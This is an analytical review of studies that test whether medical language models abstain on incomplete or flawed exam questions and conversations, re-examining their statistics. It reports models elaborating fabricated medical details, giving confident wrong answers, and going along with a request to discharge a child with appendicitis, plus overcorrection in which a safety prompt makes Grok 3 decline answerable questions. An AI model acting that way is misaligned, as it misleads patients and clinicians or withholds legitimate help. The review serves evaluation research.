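Machcha and colleagues had people review 50 questions to check whether GPT-4.1-mini had picked important facts to delete. The reviewers rated each deleted fact from 1 (irrelevant) to 3 (essential) and judged whether a human expert would abstain without it. The average rating was 2.388 and the median was 3, so the model usually picked an important fact, but not always. If each of the 49 altered questions with abstention labels received one rating, these figures imply that at least 6 of the deleted facts were rated irrelevant.

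The reviewers judged abstention appropriate for 38 of the 49. The paper compares their judgments with the abstentions of an unnamed model or models from the Qwen family:

| | Abstained | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention appropriate | 5 | 33 | 38 |
| Abstention unnecessary | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 7 | 42 | 49 |

Abstention recall is 5 out of 38, or 13%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 27%. Even 27% would be poor, because a model with that recall would still answer nearly three quarters of the questions on which an expert would abstain.

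Five of the model's seven abstentions were warranted, an abstention precision of 71% (interval about 36% to 92%). Abstaining at random would have had a precision of about 78%, because 78% of the altered questions warranted abstention. The model abstained on 13% of the questions that warranted it and 18% of those that didn't, but with only seven abstentions, the difference could easily be chance. There is therefore no sign that the model chose the right questions to abstain on, although Machcha and colleagues take its precision as a sign that it rarely abstains unnecessarily.

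Recall must vary greatly between models. If 78% of all the altered MedQA questions warrant abstention, Phi-4's recall can be at most about 4%, because it abstained on only 3.3% of them. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 49%, so its recall could be as high as 63%.

The reviewers' standard also conflicts with the answer key. They judged that a clinician could answer only about 22% of the altered questions with high confidence. GPT-4.1 answered 60 of every 100 AMBOSS questions correctly, and if the sample is representative, an expert would have abstained on at least 38 of those 60. Both standards can be reasonable, because a doctor may suspect the right disease and still want a test before treating it, whereas an exam candidate only has to find the most plausible option.

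Newer models also guess when information is missing. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini fabricated diagnoses in 18% of cases when researchers left out the supporting images, basing them on assumptions about the patient's demographic group. This figure is not reassuring, since a missing image should be easier to notice than a missing sentence, but the models did avoid inventing a diagnosis in most cases.

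### Rewording

The closest evidence on rewording that keeps a question's meaning comes from models that interpret medical images. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) had models rate breast X-rays on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to record how suspicious an image looks. Rewording the question hardly affected accuracy but changed 5% to 22% of the answers. On questions about breast density, it changed 3% to 38%.

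*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four models that read microscope slides of tissue. Rewording the question changed 8% to 23% of their answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

A model's accuracy can stay the same when its answers change, because newly right answers can offset newly wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After rewording, 8 right answers become wrong, 8 wrong answers become right and 6 wrong answers change to other wrong ones. The model has changed 22 answers and still scores 60. Abstention can be unstable in the same way. A model that abstains on 20 questions before rewording and on a different 20 afterwards has the same abstention rate both times.

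In the mammography test, a Qwen model changed 21.8% of its BI-RADS answers when the question was reworded. Most of these changes, 15.8 percentage points, were switches to "none of the above", which is close to abstaining. If a text model did this on exam questions, its abstention rate would partly depend on the tester's choice of words.

A tester who runs models at a temperature above zero should also repeat the question in its original wording, since some answers would change even without any edits.

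A model can give consistent answers without being reliable. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) compared small models on three medical question sets. Gemma 2 gave the most consistent answers when the prompt changed, but it was also the least accurate, answering 33.0% to 43.5% of questions correctly.

#### Anxious patients

Tone can affect abstention even when the medical question stays the same. In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) tested how chatbots explain words such as "rare" and "common" to patients. They sent 800 simulated patient questions to each of four models in March 2025, varying the seriousness of the condition and whether the patient sounded anxious. They counted a reply as an abstention if it gave no number.

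The paper reports the overall and anxious rates. The calm rates below follow from those, assuming that half of the questions were anxious.

| Model | Calm wording | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 88.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 61.2% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 42.8% |

Across the models, anxious wording multiplied the odds of abstaining by 4.63, and a more serious condition multiplied them by 3.25. The meaning of "rare" doesn't depend on the patient's mood, so greater medical uncertainty probably doesn't explain the effect of anxious wording. The models may have learned to avoid alarming people with numbers. If so, these abstentions are more like following a policy than recognising a gap in knowledge.

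The abstentions may still have prevented some bad answers. When Jackson and colleagues required a number, the models interpreted "rare" as 4.2% on average, while European Commission guidelines for side effects define it as 0.01% to 0.1%. A patient might be better off with no number than with one more than 40 times too high. But the models abstained more when the patient sounded worried, and a patient's worry is a poor guide to whether the model's number is wrong. The numbers also shifted significantly with tone or severity in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and word.

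This task differs from a multiple-choice exam, and the models could decline to give a number while still explaining the word in other ways. Given this result, abstention should not be tested only with the neutral prose of exam questions.

### Invented details

Adding a fabricated detail to a question tests whether a model checks the information it is given. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short medical cases that each contained one fabricated detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". One chatbot described the non-existent Helkand Disease as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

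The six models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. A prompt warning them about possible false information reduced the average from 66% to 44%.

In a follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 by default accepted the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single warning prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, so the model could evidently recognise most of the fabrications but usually didn't reject them unless prompted.

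A warning might also make a model reject real findings that it has rarely seen, just as a warning about wrong answers made GPT-4 Turbo abstain more on both answerable and unanswerable questions. A tester could check this by mixing invented terms with real but obscure ones. A hospital would need to know how often the model rejects real terms as well as how often it accepts invented ones.

Invented terms are useful because the tester knows in advance that they refer to nothing real. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used 45 questions about orthodontic entities that don't exist, so any substantive elaboration was unsupported. They also argue against counting all fabrications equally, because an invented treatment protocol can do more harm than an invented citation.

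False claims about real treatments are harder to spot. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes research on fabricated recommendations in hospital discharge notes. The researchers concluded that a claim's style influenced the models more than its accuracy did. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the same research, adds that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

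None of these tests measures abstention in the exam sense, and abstaining would often be the wrong response. A model given a raised "serum neurostatin" in the chlamydia case should still diagnose chlamydia and flag the test as unfamiliar. A multiple-choice format doesn't let it flag the test, so if it picks chlamydia, the tester can't tell whether it rejected the false detail or treated it as real but unimportant.

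### The conformal guarantee on altered questions

The conformal guarantee doesn't carry over from intact questions to altered ones. If s is the score of the correct option on an altered question and q is the threshold from intact questions, the sets for altered questions contain the correct answer with probability

P(s ≤ q).

The proof does not guarantee 90% coverage when information is removed from the question. Removing information tends to lower the probability the model gives the correct option, which raises that option's nonconformity score and pushes it out of the prediction set.

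In this invented example, a tester uses LAC scores and counts how much probability the model gave the correct option on 100 intact and 100 altered questions:

| Probability of the correct option | Intact questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.50 | 70 | 50 |
| 0.12 to 0.50 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.04 to 0.12 | 6 | 15 |
| Below 0.04 | 4 | 10 |

If the tester calibrates on intact questions, the sets include every option to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.12. They contain the correct answer for 90 of the 100 intact questions but only 75 of the 100 altered ones. If the model spreads its probability over more options, the sets may grow a little, which would give the user some warning. If the model instead becomes confident in a wrong diagnosis, the sets stay small and leave out the right one.

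If the tester recalibrates using altered questions, the cut-off drops to 0.04 and the sets again contain the correct answer 90% of the time. This is because the lower cut-off admits more options, not because the model has improved. The alterations now result in larger sets instead of missing answers.

MedAbstain seems to use this second method. Machcha and colleagues describe splitting each dataset into calibration and test questions, which implies a new threshold for each version of the questions. This is a valid way to compare uncertainty between versions, but it doesn't show how a system calibrated on complete cases would perform when a patient leaves something out. They could test that by applying the thresholds from the original questions to the altered ones and counting how often the sets miss the correct answer.

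Recalibration has another drawback when the altered questions include an abstention option. Calibration treats any probability on that option as misplaced, so a model that correctly shifts towards abstaining appears more uncertain.

Clinics see a mix of complete and incomplete histories. If 30% of cases were like the altered questions in the example, a system calibrated only on complete cases would include the right answer 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 75% = 85.5% of the time. Calibrating on the clinic's own mix of cases would restore the average to 90%, but the rate for patients with incomplete histories would still be lower.

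## Removing the correct answer and rewording the abstention option

When a tester deletes a clue, people can disagree about whether the question still has an answer. Deleting the correct option instead, such as chlamydia in the case of the young man, avoids most of that disagreement because every remaining option is wrong. The model can then avoid a false action only by choosing the abstention option. MedAbstain does not test this because Machcha and colleagues kept the correct answer in every list.

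### "None of the other answers"

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in each of 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. In March and April 2025, six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, reasoning step by step.

| Model | Right on originals | Right on altered questions | Net loss |
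|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55 | 29 | 26 |

(The paper's text matches three of these losses with the wrong models. The figures above come from its table, which adds up.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model reasoning about the patient should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. They take the losses as a sign that models rely on familiar answer patterns instead.

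But the altered questions are also harder for someone who reasons. A student who can't name the cause of the infection may still recognise chlamydia when it appears in the list. If it isn't listed, the student has to recall the diagnosis or know enough about the other three diseases to rule them all out. The study had no human test-takers, so it's unclear how much of the loss is specific to language models.

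A model may also assume that the correct answer is in the list, as it nearly always is in an exam. Suppose it starts with a 5% suspicion that the answer is missing, and the case fits chlamydia ten times as well as syphilis, the best option left. The odds that the answer is missing are then roughly

(0.05 / 0.95) × 10 ≈ 0.53.

The odds in favour of rejecting the whole list are about 1 to 2, so syphilis is the better answer. Rejecting the list would make sense only if chlamydia fit more than 19 times as well as syphilis. If a warning in the prompt raised the model's estimated probability that the correct answer was missing to 50%, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of rejecting the list, so the same medical knowledge can lead to either choice.

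GPT-4o lost 25 of its 58 right answers, while DeepSeek-R1 lost only 6 of 63. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were the only reasoning models in the group. They may have worked out a diagnosis first, then compared it with the options and found no match.

#### The questions that failed the check

The clinician's check matters for every test of this type, because a tester who skips it will count some sensible answers as false actions. If 68 of 100 questions passed, the other 32 presumably still had a defensible answer after the correct one was removed. Medical exams often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step, and when the best option is missing, the second best may be reasonable.

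Newer models do much better on a similar test. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers is correct". Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash chose a wrong option on about 10% to 20% of the questions. Afrasyab told the models in the prompt that the answer might not be listed and that they should say so if it wasn't, and describes this as close to a best case for them.

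These scores may be too high. If a third of the questions still had a defensible answer, as in Bedi and colleagues' sample, a model that rejected every listed answer 80% to 90% of the time must have rejected some that a clinician would accept. The two samples contain different questions, so this is only a suspicion. Offering the same option on the intact questions would show how often the warning makes models reject a correct answer.

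### CLEAR

CLEAR, a benchmark that Guo and colleagues published in May 2026, varies the number of wrong options and the wording of the abstention option. It covers 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The open models answered 1,200 questions each from MedMCQA, MedQA and the JAMA cases, and the GPT models answered 400 from each set.

For every question, a program builds several lists of options:

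1. It draws one wrong option at random, then two, then three. MedQA questions also get a list with four.
2. It adds the correct answer to each list, to measure accuracy.
3. It replaces the correct answer with "None of the Above", then "I don't know", then "I need assistance", to measure abstention under each wording.

The chlamydia question might first offer a choice between chlamydia and lupus, and then between lupus and "None of the Above". Each model answered once directly and once after step-by-step reasoning.

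A list with k wrong options has k + 1 options, so a blind guesser picks the target with probability 1/(k + 1). The table compares this probability with the results on the JAMA cases, using "None of the Above" and direct answers.

| Wrong options | Blind guessing | Accuracy, average of 17 models | Abstention, average of 17 models | Accuracy, GPT-5.2 | Abstention, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
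| 1 | 50% | 71.1% | 55.8% | 90.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 33% | 59.3% | 36.8% | 83.8% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 25% | 52.5% | 26.0% | 78.5% | 50.7% |

When all three answers offered were wrong, the average model rejected them all barely more often than random guessing would. The averages were a little higher on MedMCQA (32.1%) and MedQA (38.4%). GPT-5.2 reached 51.5% on MedMCQA and 74.0% on MedQA.

Guo and colleagues stress that abstention falls faster than accuracy as the list of options grows, about three times as fast for GPT-5.2. Much of this difference is expected, because every extra wrong option is another chance to make a mistake. If a model rejected each wrong option independently 83.8% of the time, it would reject all three 0.838³ = 59% of the time. GPT-5.2's rate of 50.7% is not much lower.

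Eight of the 17 models rejected the list less than 25% of the time, the rate expected from blind guessing. Guo and colleagues interpret rates below chance as an active aversion to abstaining, but the design of the wrong options could also explain them. Exam writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so a model that always picked the most plausible medical option would never abstain, even without an aversion to the words "None of the Above". Blind guessing is still a useful minimum, because a rate of 25% is no evidence of skill.

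#### When abstaining is always right

CLEAR never offers "None of the Above" next to the correct answer. A program that picked it whenever it appeared would score 100%.

On MedQA with three wrong options, Llama-3.1-8B found the correct answer 62.1% of the time when it was listed and rejected the list 78.2% of the time when it wasn't. This contradicts the paper's claim that every model does much worse at rejecting lists than at finding the correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B also rejected these lists more often than GPT-5.2, which found the correct answer 92.2% of the time when it was listed. Llama-3.1-8B may just tend to choose "None of the Above", since it is unlikely to be better than GPT-5.2 at ruling out diseases. A model with that tendency would also reject many lists that contain the correct answer.

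### The humility deficit

Guo and colleagues call the gap between the two scores the humility deficit:

humility deficit = accuracy − abstention rate.

They conclude that it grows as models get larger, and that scaling therefore makes models more knowledgeable without making them more cautious. These are the results for 12 of the models on the JAMA cases, with three wrong options:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Abstention (%) | Deficit (points) |
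|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.4 | 24.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3 | 42.5 | 9.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 67.2 | 31.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.5 | 7.3 | 23.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 40.0 | 8.1 | 31.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.8 | 21.8 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58.7 | 19.5 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7 | 25.2 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.7 | 34.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.3 | 21.0 | 40.3 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 29.8 | 39.4 |
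| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 50.7 | 27.8 |

Llama-3.2-1B has the smallest deficit of all 17 models, and its two scores are what blind guessing would produce. A model that scored 100% on both tests would also have a deficit of zero. The deficit can be large only between those extremes, so it has to grow at first as models' scores rise above chance.

The deficit can also grow while abstention improves. From the smallest to the largest Gemma model, abstention rose by 12.2 points and accuracy by 28.2, so the deficit grew by 16. Among the Llama models, abstention nearly doubled between 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the deficit still grew. Abstention then fell from 42.5% to 31.7% between 8 and 70 billion parameters, the clearest case of a larger model being less cautious. But across all 17 models, the more accurate ones tended to abstain more, with a rank correlation of 0.58.

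According to the paper's discussion, GPT-5.2 had the highest accuracy and the lowest abstention rate. But in the paper's figures for the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 abstained 50.7% of the time, the highest rate among the 17 models. Its abstention rate was the second highest on MedQA and the fourth highest on MedMCQA. Its deficit on the JAMA cases is close to the average of 26.5 points and well below GPT-4o's.

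Lower accuracy also counts as an improvement under this measure. On the JAMA cases, step-by-step reasoning raised the average abstention rate by 2.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 2.0, so the deficit shrank by 4.4. Nearly half of that reduction came from getting more questions wrong. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 13.2 points, which would have shrunk its deficit by the same amount even if its abstention rate had not changed.

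GPT-5.2 found the correct answer in 78.5% of the cases but, when that answer was removed, rejected the wrong ones in only 50.7%. This deficit means that in at least 27.8% of the cases, it picked the correct answer when it was listed and a wrong one when it wasn't. For GPT-4o, the figure is at least 39.4%. That is a serious weakness in a system that might be given somebody else's list of diagnoses. The true shares could be higher, and Guo and colleagues could calculate them by matching the two versions of each question.

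### Three ways to abstain

When the correct answer was removed from the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time. When that option was reworded, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in 25% of cases and "I need assistance" in 20%, although it was still the only way to avoid a wrong answer. Guessing blindly among the four options would give 25%. Averaged over all 17 models, the three wordings rank in the same order on all three question sets. Even when there was only one wrong option to choose instead, the models chose "I need assistance" only 36% of the time on average, 14 points below chance.

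Guo and colleagues explain this order by suggesting that models abstain less often when the wording makes them appear less authoritative. In their account, "None of the Above" is a confident verdict, "I don't know" gives up some authority, and "I need assistance" hands the decision to someone else.

At least two other explanations are possible. First, the wordings don't mean the same thing, and a model that has recognised chlamydia would be saying something false if it chose "I don't know". Second, "None of the above" is a common exam option and sometimes the right one, whereas "I need assistance" is almost never correct. A tester could separate the effects of familiarity and authority by adding an assertive option that is rare in exams, such as "This list is wrong".

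The paper also suggests a cause, training on human ratings, which is meant to make models helpful but can leave them too eager to comply. CLEAR can't test this because all its models had been trained to follow instructions. However, in Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison of training stages, training on human preferences mostly increased abstention.

#### "I don't know" beside "None of the Above"

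In another experiment, Guo and colleagues gave the model three wrong options, "None of the Above" and "I don't know". The prompt told the model to choose "None of the Above" if it could confidently rule out every answer, and "I don't know" if it wasn't certain enough to make a diagnosis. Random guessing would select a wrong answer 60% of the time and each of the other two options 20% of the time.

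| Question set | Wrong answers before adding "I don't know" | Wrong answers after | "I don't know" | "None of the Above" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 68% | 63% | 8% | 29% |
| MedQA | 62% | 52% | 9% | 39% |
| JAMA cases | 74% | 71% | 5% | 24% |

These are averages over the 17 models. The first column follows from the published abstention rates for direct answers, and the last is what remains after the other two choices.

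According to the abstract, merely including "I don't know" increases wrong answers. On average, though, wrong answers seem to have decreased on all three sets, if the later figures are also for direct answers. The claim holds for some models. GPT-5.2's wrong answers rose by 3 percentage points on the JAMA cases, only about 12 of 400 questions, and fell by 2 points on MedQA. With step-by-step reasoning, they instead rose by 7 points on MedQA and fell by 6 on the JAMA cases. The models sampled their replies at random, so the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

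The effects on some small models are too large to dismiss in this way. With the addition, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-4B and two small Qwen models gave far fewer wrong answers on MedMCQA and MedQA when they answered directly, but their wrong answers rose by 10 to 30 points when they reasoned first. Guo and colleagues had expected "I don't know" to draw answers away from the other options, but this happened in only four of the 17 models.

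GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with 25% of the JAMA cases when that was the only way to avoid picking a listed answer. Most of those earlier choices were therefore probably rejections of the listed answers and had little to do with ignorance. GPT-5.2 also had good reason to be unsure, because it got 21.5% of the JAMA cases wrong even when the correct answer was listed.

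### "I abstain"

The MedQAbstain benchmark, from *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, words the abstention option as "I abstain" and includes a warning about clinical consequences. It varies the complexity of the wrong options and the type of input, and requires models to state their confidence. The paper finds that leading models overcommit in every setting.

The wording "I abstain" removes one possible reason for a model to choose a wrong answer. "I don't know" can be false if the model has ruled out every listed answer, so a model that interprets the options literally might avoid it. "I abstain" is accurate both in that case and when the model has no idea which answer is correct.

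In one condition, the tester also hides the question. The model might be given only lupus, tuberculosis, syphilis and "I abstain", with no patient described. Abstaining here takes no medical knowledge, because there is no information about the patient, so a gap in that knowledge can't explain a failure to abstain. The models still rarely abstained. They may have answered as if taking an exam with no penalty for guessing, despite the warning about consequences. Some may also have memorised a public question set and used the options to recall the missing question.

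This finding is hard to reconcile with Afrasyab's result, where new models rejected the listed answers at least 80% of the time. The prompts may explain much of the difference. Afrasyab's prompt told the models that the correct answer might not be listed, and its abstention option made a claim about the answers. "I abstain" is closer to "I need assistance", the option that models in CLEAR chose least often.

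### "Insufficient information"

In *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues had five models answer 500 MedMCQA questions and state their confidence in each answer. The models then answered the same questions with the correct option replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The researchers counted a wrong answer as an unsafe confident error if the model's stated confidence in it was above 80%.

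| Model | Abstained | Wrong answers | Unsafe confident errors | Average confidence, intact → answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% | 91% → 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% | 90% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% | 81% → 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.6% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 91% → 97% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% | 99% → 100% |

The Llama row can't be right, because it shows more confident errors than total errors. Its abstentions and wrong answers add up to only 95.4%. The figures would fit if the program couldn't read the other 4.6% of replies and counted them as errors in one column but not the other.

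GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o, but only 23% of its wrong answers came with a stated confidence above 80%, compared with 69% of GPT-4o's. A clinic that withheld every answer with a confidence of 80% or less would see 19 wrong answers per 100 altered questions from GPT-5 and 43 from GPT-4o. The clinic would also lose many of GPT-5's right answers, since the model's average confidence on intact questions was only 81%.

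Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that models' confidence hardly responds to missing information. That fairly describes the two small open models, whose confidence rose when the correct answer was removed. But GPT-5's confidence did respond, falling by 12 points, even though the model rarely chose the abstention option.

The wording of that option may be part of the reason. The researchers removed an answer but kept all the facts about the patient. In the chlamydia case, the sexual history and urine results would still point to chlamydia. A model that reached this diagnosis would be correct to treat the information as sufficient and the list of answers as faulty, but there is no option for that.

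GPT-5.2's results in CLEAR fit this explanation, because it rejected 51.5% of MedMCQA lists when the option was "None of the Above". But GPT-4o does not fit, since it rejected 40.2% in CLEAR and 38.2% here, and the wording seems to have made little difference. The two studies used different prompts and question samples, and GPT-5.2 is a different model from GPT-5.

#### Warnings about incomplete details

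The same study also tested warnings on intact questions, ranging from a note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a statement that the information might not be enough to make a diagnosis with certainty. Accuracy barely changed. GPT-5 scored 82.8% without a warning and 83.6% with the strongest one, while its average confidence went from 81% to 80%.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues regard the models' steady confidence as a failure to account for uncertainty. But the notes didn't remove any details, and the models were right about as often as before. GPT-5 was already slightly underconfident, so lowering its confidence would have worsened its calibration.

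With the strongest warning, unsafe confident errors also fell, from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o and from 24.8% to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 2 points, and GPT-4o-mini's fell by about the same amount.

### Rejecting the options and admitting ignorance

Rejecting every option requires knowledge, while admitting ignorance requires a model to notice that it lacks knowledge. In the chlamydia case with chlamydia removed, a model could be in any of these positions:

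| The model | "None of the above" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises chlamydia | True, and the model can tell | False |
| Has no idea of the cause | True, but the model can't tell | True, and the model can tell |
| Firmly believes it is syphilis | True, but the model believes otherwise | True, but the model doesn't realise it |

A high score on one kind of abstention therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high score on the other. For example, model A might be able to identify the diagnosis in 80 of 100 cases and guess in the rest without detecting that it is guessing. Model B might be able to identify it in only 40 but always detect when it can't. If the tester removes the correct answers and offers both "None of the above" and "I don't know", A chooses "None of the above" 80 times and commits 20 false actions. B chooses "None of the above" 40 times and "I don't know" 60 times, and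 commits no false actions. A test that counted only "None of the above" would still rank A far above B.

GPT-5.2 resembles model A in CLEAR, where it rejected about half of the lists and almost never admitted uncertainty. The MetaMedQA results also suggest that the two abilities can develop separately. GPT-4.1-nano identified a larger share of the unanswerable questions than of those with no correct option, while GPT-5.5 identified a larger share of those with no correct option.

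Reasoning may also affect them differently. The two reasoning models lost the least accuracy when Bedi and colleagues removed the correct answer, and step-by-step prompts raised the average rejection rate on all three of CLEAR's question sets. But reasoning training made models worse at abstaining on the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench. Working through a case may help a model find the diagnosis and see that it isn't listed, but may not help if the model can't find a diagnosis.

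To measure both abilities, a tester could offer "None of the above" and "I don't know" on every question, and show each question once with the correct answer and once without it. Choosing "None of the above" when the correct answer is listed would count as a mistake, which would expose a model that favours the phrase. The tester could also check whether the model says "I don't know" mainly on questions it gets wrong when it has to answer. CLEAR's test with both options uses only lists without a correct answer, so it can't show whether a model chooses "None of the above" when the correct answer is listed, or whether it says "I don't know" when it should.

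## From exam questions to clinical use

A model taking a multiple-choice exam can only answer or decline, but a doctor with an uncertain case has more choices. If a young man with pain on urinating hasn't mentioned his sexual history, she can ask about it. She can also order a chlamydia test, start treatment while waiting for the result, refer him to a sexual health clinic, or tell him that an infection is likely but not certain. How often a model declines exam questions may therefore not predict whether it asks sensible questions in a conversation.

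### Five models on exams and in conversation

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, compared the two settings directly. Premature closure is the medical term for settling on a diagnosis before gathering enough information. Between November 2025 and April 2026, they gave five models:

- 500 MedQA questions, half of them with the correct answer removed
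- 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, a collection from more than 60 African medical schools, again half with the correct answer removed
- 861 conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians
- 191 adversarial requests from HealthBench Professional, in which physicians tried to draw an unsafe answer out of the model

On the exam questions, the model could return a letter or leave the answer blank. The questions with no correct option were not marked. Leaving every answer blank could have worked well in CLEAR, but not here, because half the questions still had their correct option. A failure on the exam questions is a false action, while a failure in the conversations is a confident or specific reply when the model should have asked for information, expressed uncertainty, referred the patient to someone else or refused.

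The table shows failure rates in percent, first with a standard prompt and then with a safety prompt that encouraged caution.

| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA | HealthBench | Adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 34 → 28 | 77 → 62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 68 → 47 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 73 → 34 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 53 | 74 → 48 | 45 → 38 | 91 → 82 |
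| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 82 → 66 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |

With the standard prompt, the five models ranked in the same order on both exams, but the order changed in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest failure rate on both exams and the lowest on the adversarial requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best on both exams and the second worst on HealthBench.

The rank correlation between failures on MedQA and on HealthBench is 0.2, and between MedQA and the adversarial requests it is −0.1. Five models are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out, because only a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the rankings would be statistically significant. Leaving out Claude alone changes the −0.1 to 0.8. The table does show that a model can do poorly on the exam measure and comparatively well on another, so a low false-action rate does not guarantee caution elsewhere.

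There was also little reason to expect results on the adversarial requests to match the exam results. One request describes a five-year-old with three days of sharp pain in the lower right abdomen, a fever and several classic signs of appendicitis, and instructs the model to write notes discharging the child with oral antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed the discharge under both prompts. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek R1 mentioned the risk but went along with the plan, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The description contains enough information that a model can diagnose appendicitis with high confidence and still fail. The request tests whether the model will contradict the user, which is a different ability from noticing that a list has no correct option.

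The false-action rates on the exam questions are probably too high. Bedi and colleagues had a clinician check 100 altered questions, and 32 failed. Handler and colleagues don't describe a similar check. If 32% of Handler and colleagues' altered questions also had a defensible answer, and the models always chose it, the false-action rate on the remaining questions would be 72% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

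Guo and colleagues tested three wordings and found that the way of abstaining matters too. The later Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in Afrasyab's test, where the prompt warned that the answer might be missing. So a false-action rate from one exam may not predict even the rate on another exam with a different prompt.

### Urgent and seemingly harmless questions

The HealthBench conversations fell into four groups. In 181, the patient's message lacked information but contained no obvious sign of danger. Another 180 lacked information and were possibly urgent. Of the rest, 250 had enough information for a direct answer and 250 called for hedging or a further question.

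With the standard prompt, the models failed on 73% to 96% of the low-risk conversations (81% on average) and 5% to 36% of the urgent ones (19% on average). Low-risk conversations made up only a fifth of the total but accounted for about three quarters of GPT-5.4's failures.

Handler and colleagues conclude that models respond to explicit signs of danger but overlook missing information when a case looks harmless. That may be right, but the urgent and low-risk conversations are graded by different criteria. A model fails an urgent conversation if it gives advice without directing the patient to appropriate care, and a low-risk one if it answers without asking for more information. A model that habitually recommends seeing a doctor and rarely asks questions could therefore produce the same contrast without assessing urgency. Counting the clarifying questions in both groups would help separate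 these explanations. The standard prompt may also have discouraged questions, because it asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response".

Some of the low-risk failures are mild. In one case, a patient described recurrent hand tremors and gave little context. Grok 3 listed possible causes and offered interim advice before recommending follow-up care, and scored 8% on the physicians' criteria. With the safety prompt, it mentioned the causes briefly, put an examination first and explained when to seek emergency care, and scored 75%. The second reply is better, but the first is much less serious than sending home a child with appendicitis, even though each counts as one failure.

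### What the safety prompt cost

For the exams, the safety prompt instructed the model to abstain unless it was highly confident that one option was clearly correct. The average false-action rate fell from about 70% to 48% on both exams. Four of the five models lost an average of only one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions.

This result is better than the one Madhusudhan and colleagues got by warning models about wrong answers, which made the models decline answerable and unanswerable questions alike. It suggests that the four models could already recognise many of the flawed questions but needed an instruction to act on what they recognised.

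Grok 3 was the exception. Its false-action rate on MedQA fell furthest, from 75% to 29%, but its accuracy on intact questions also fell, which Handler and colleagues treat as overcorrection. With the safety prompt, Grok 3 had the lowest false-action rate on both exams, so a hospital that chose a model and prompt by this measure alone would have chosen that combination, even though it still failed on 76% of the adversarial requests.

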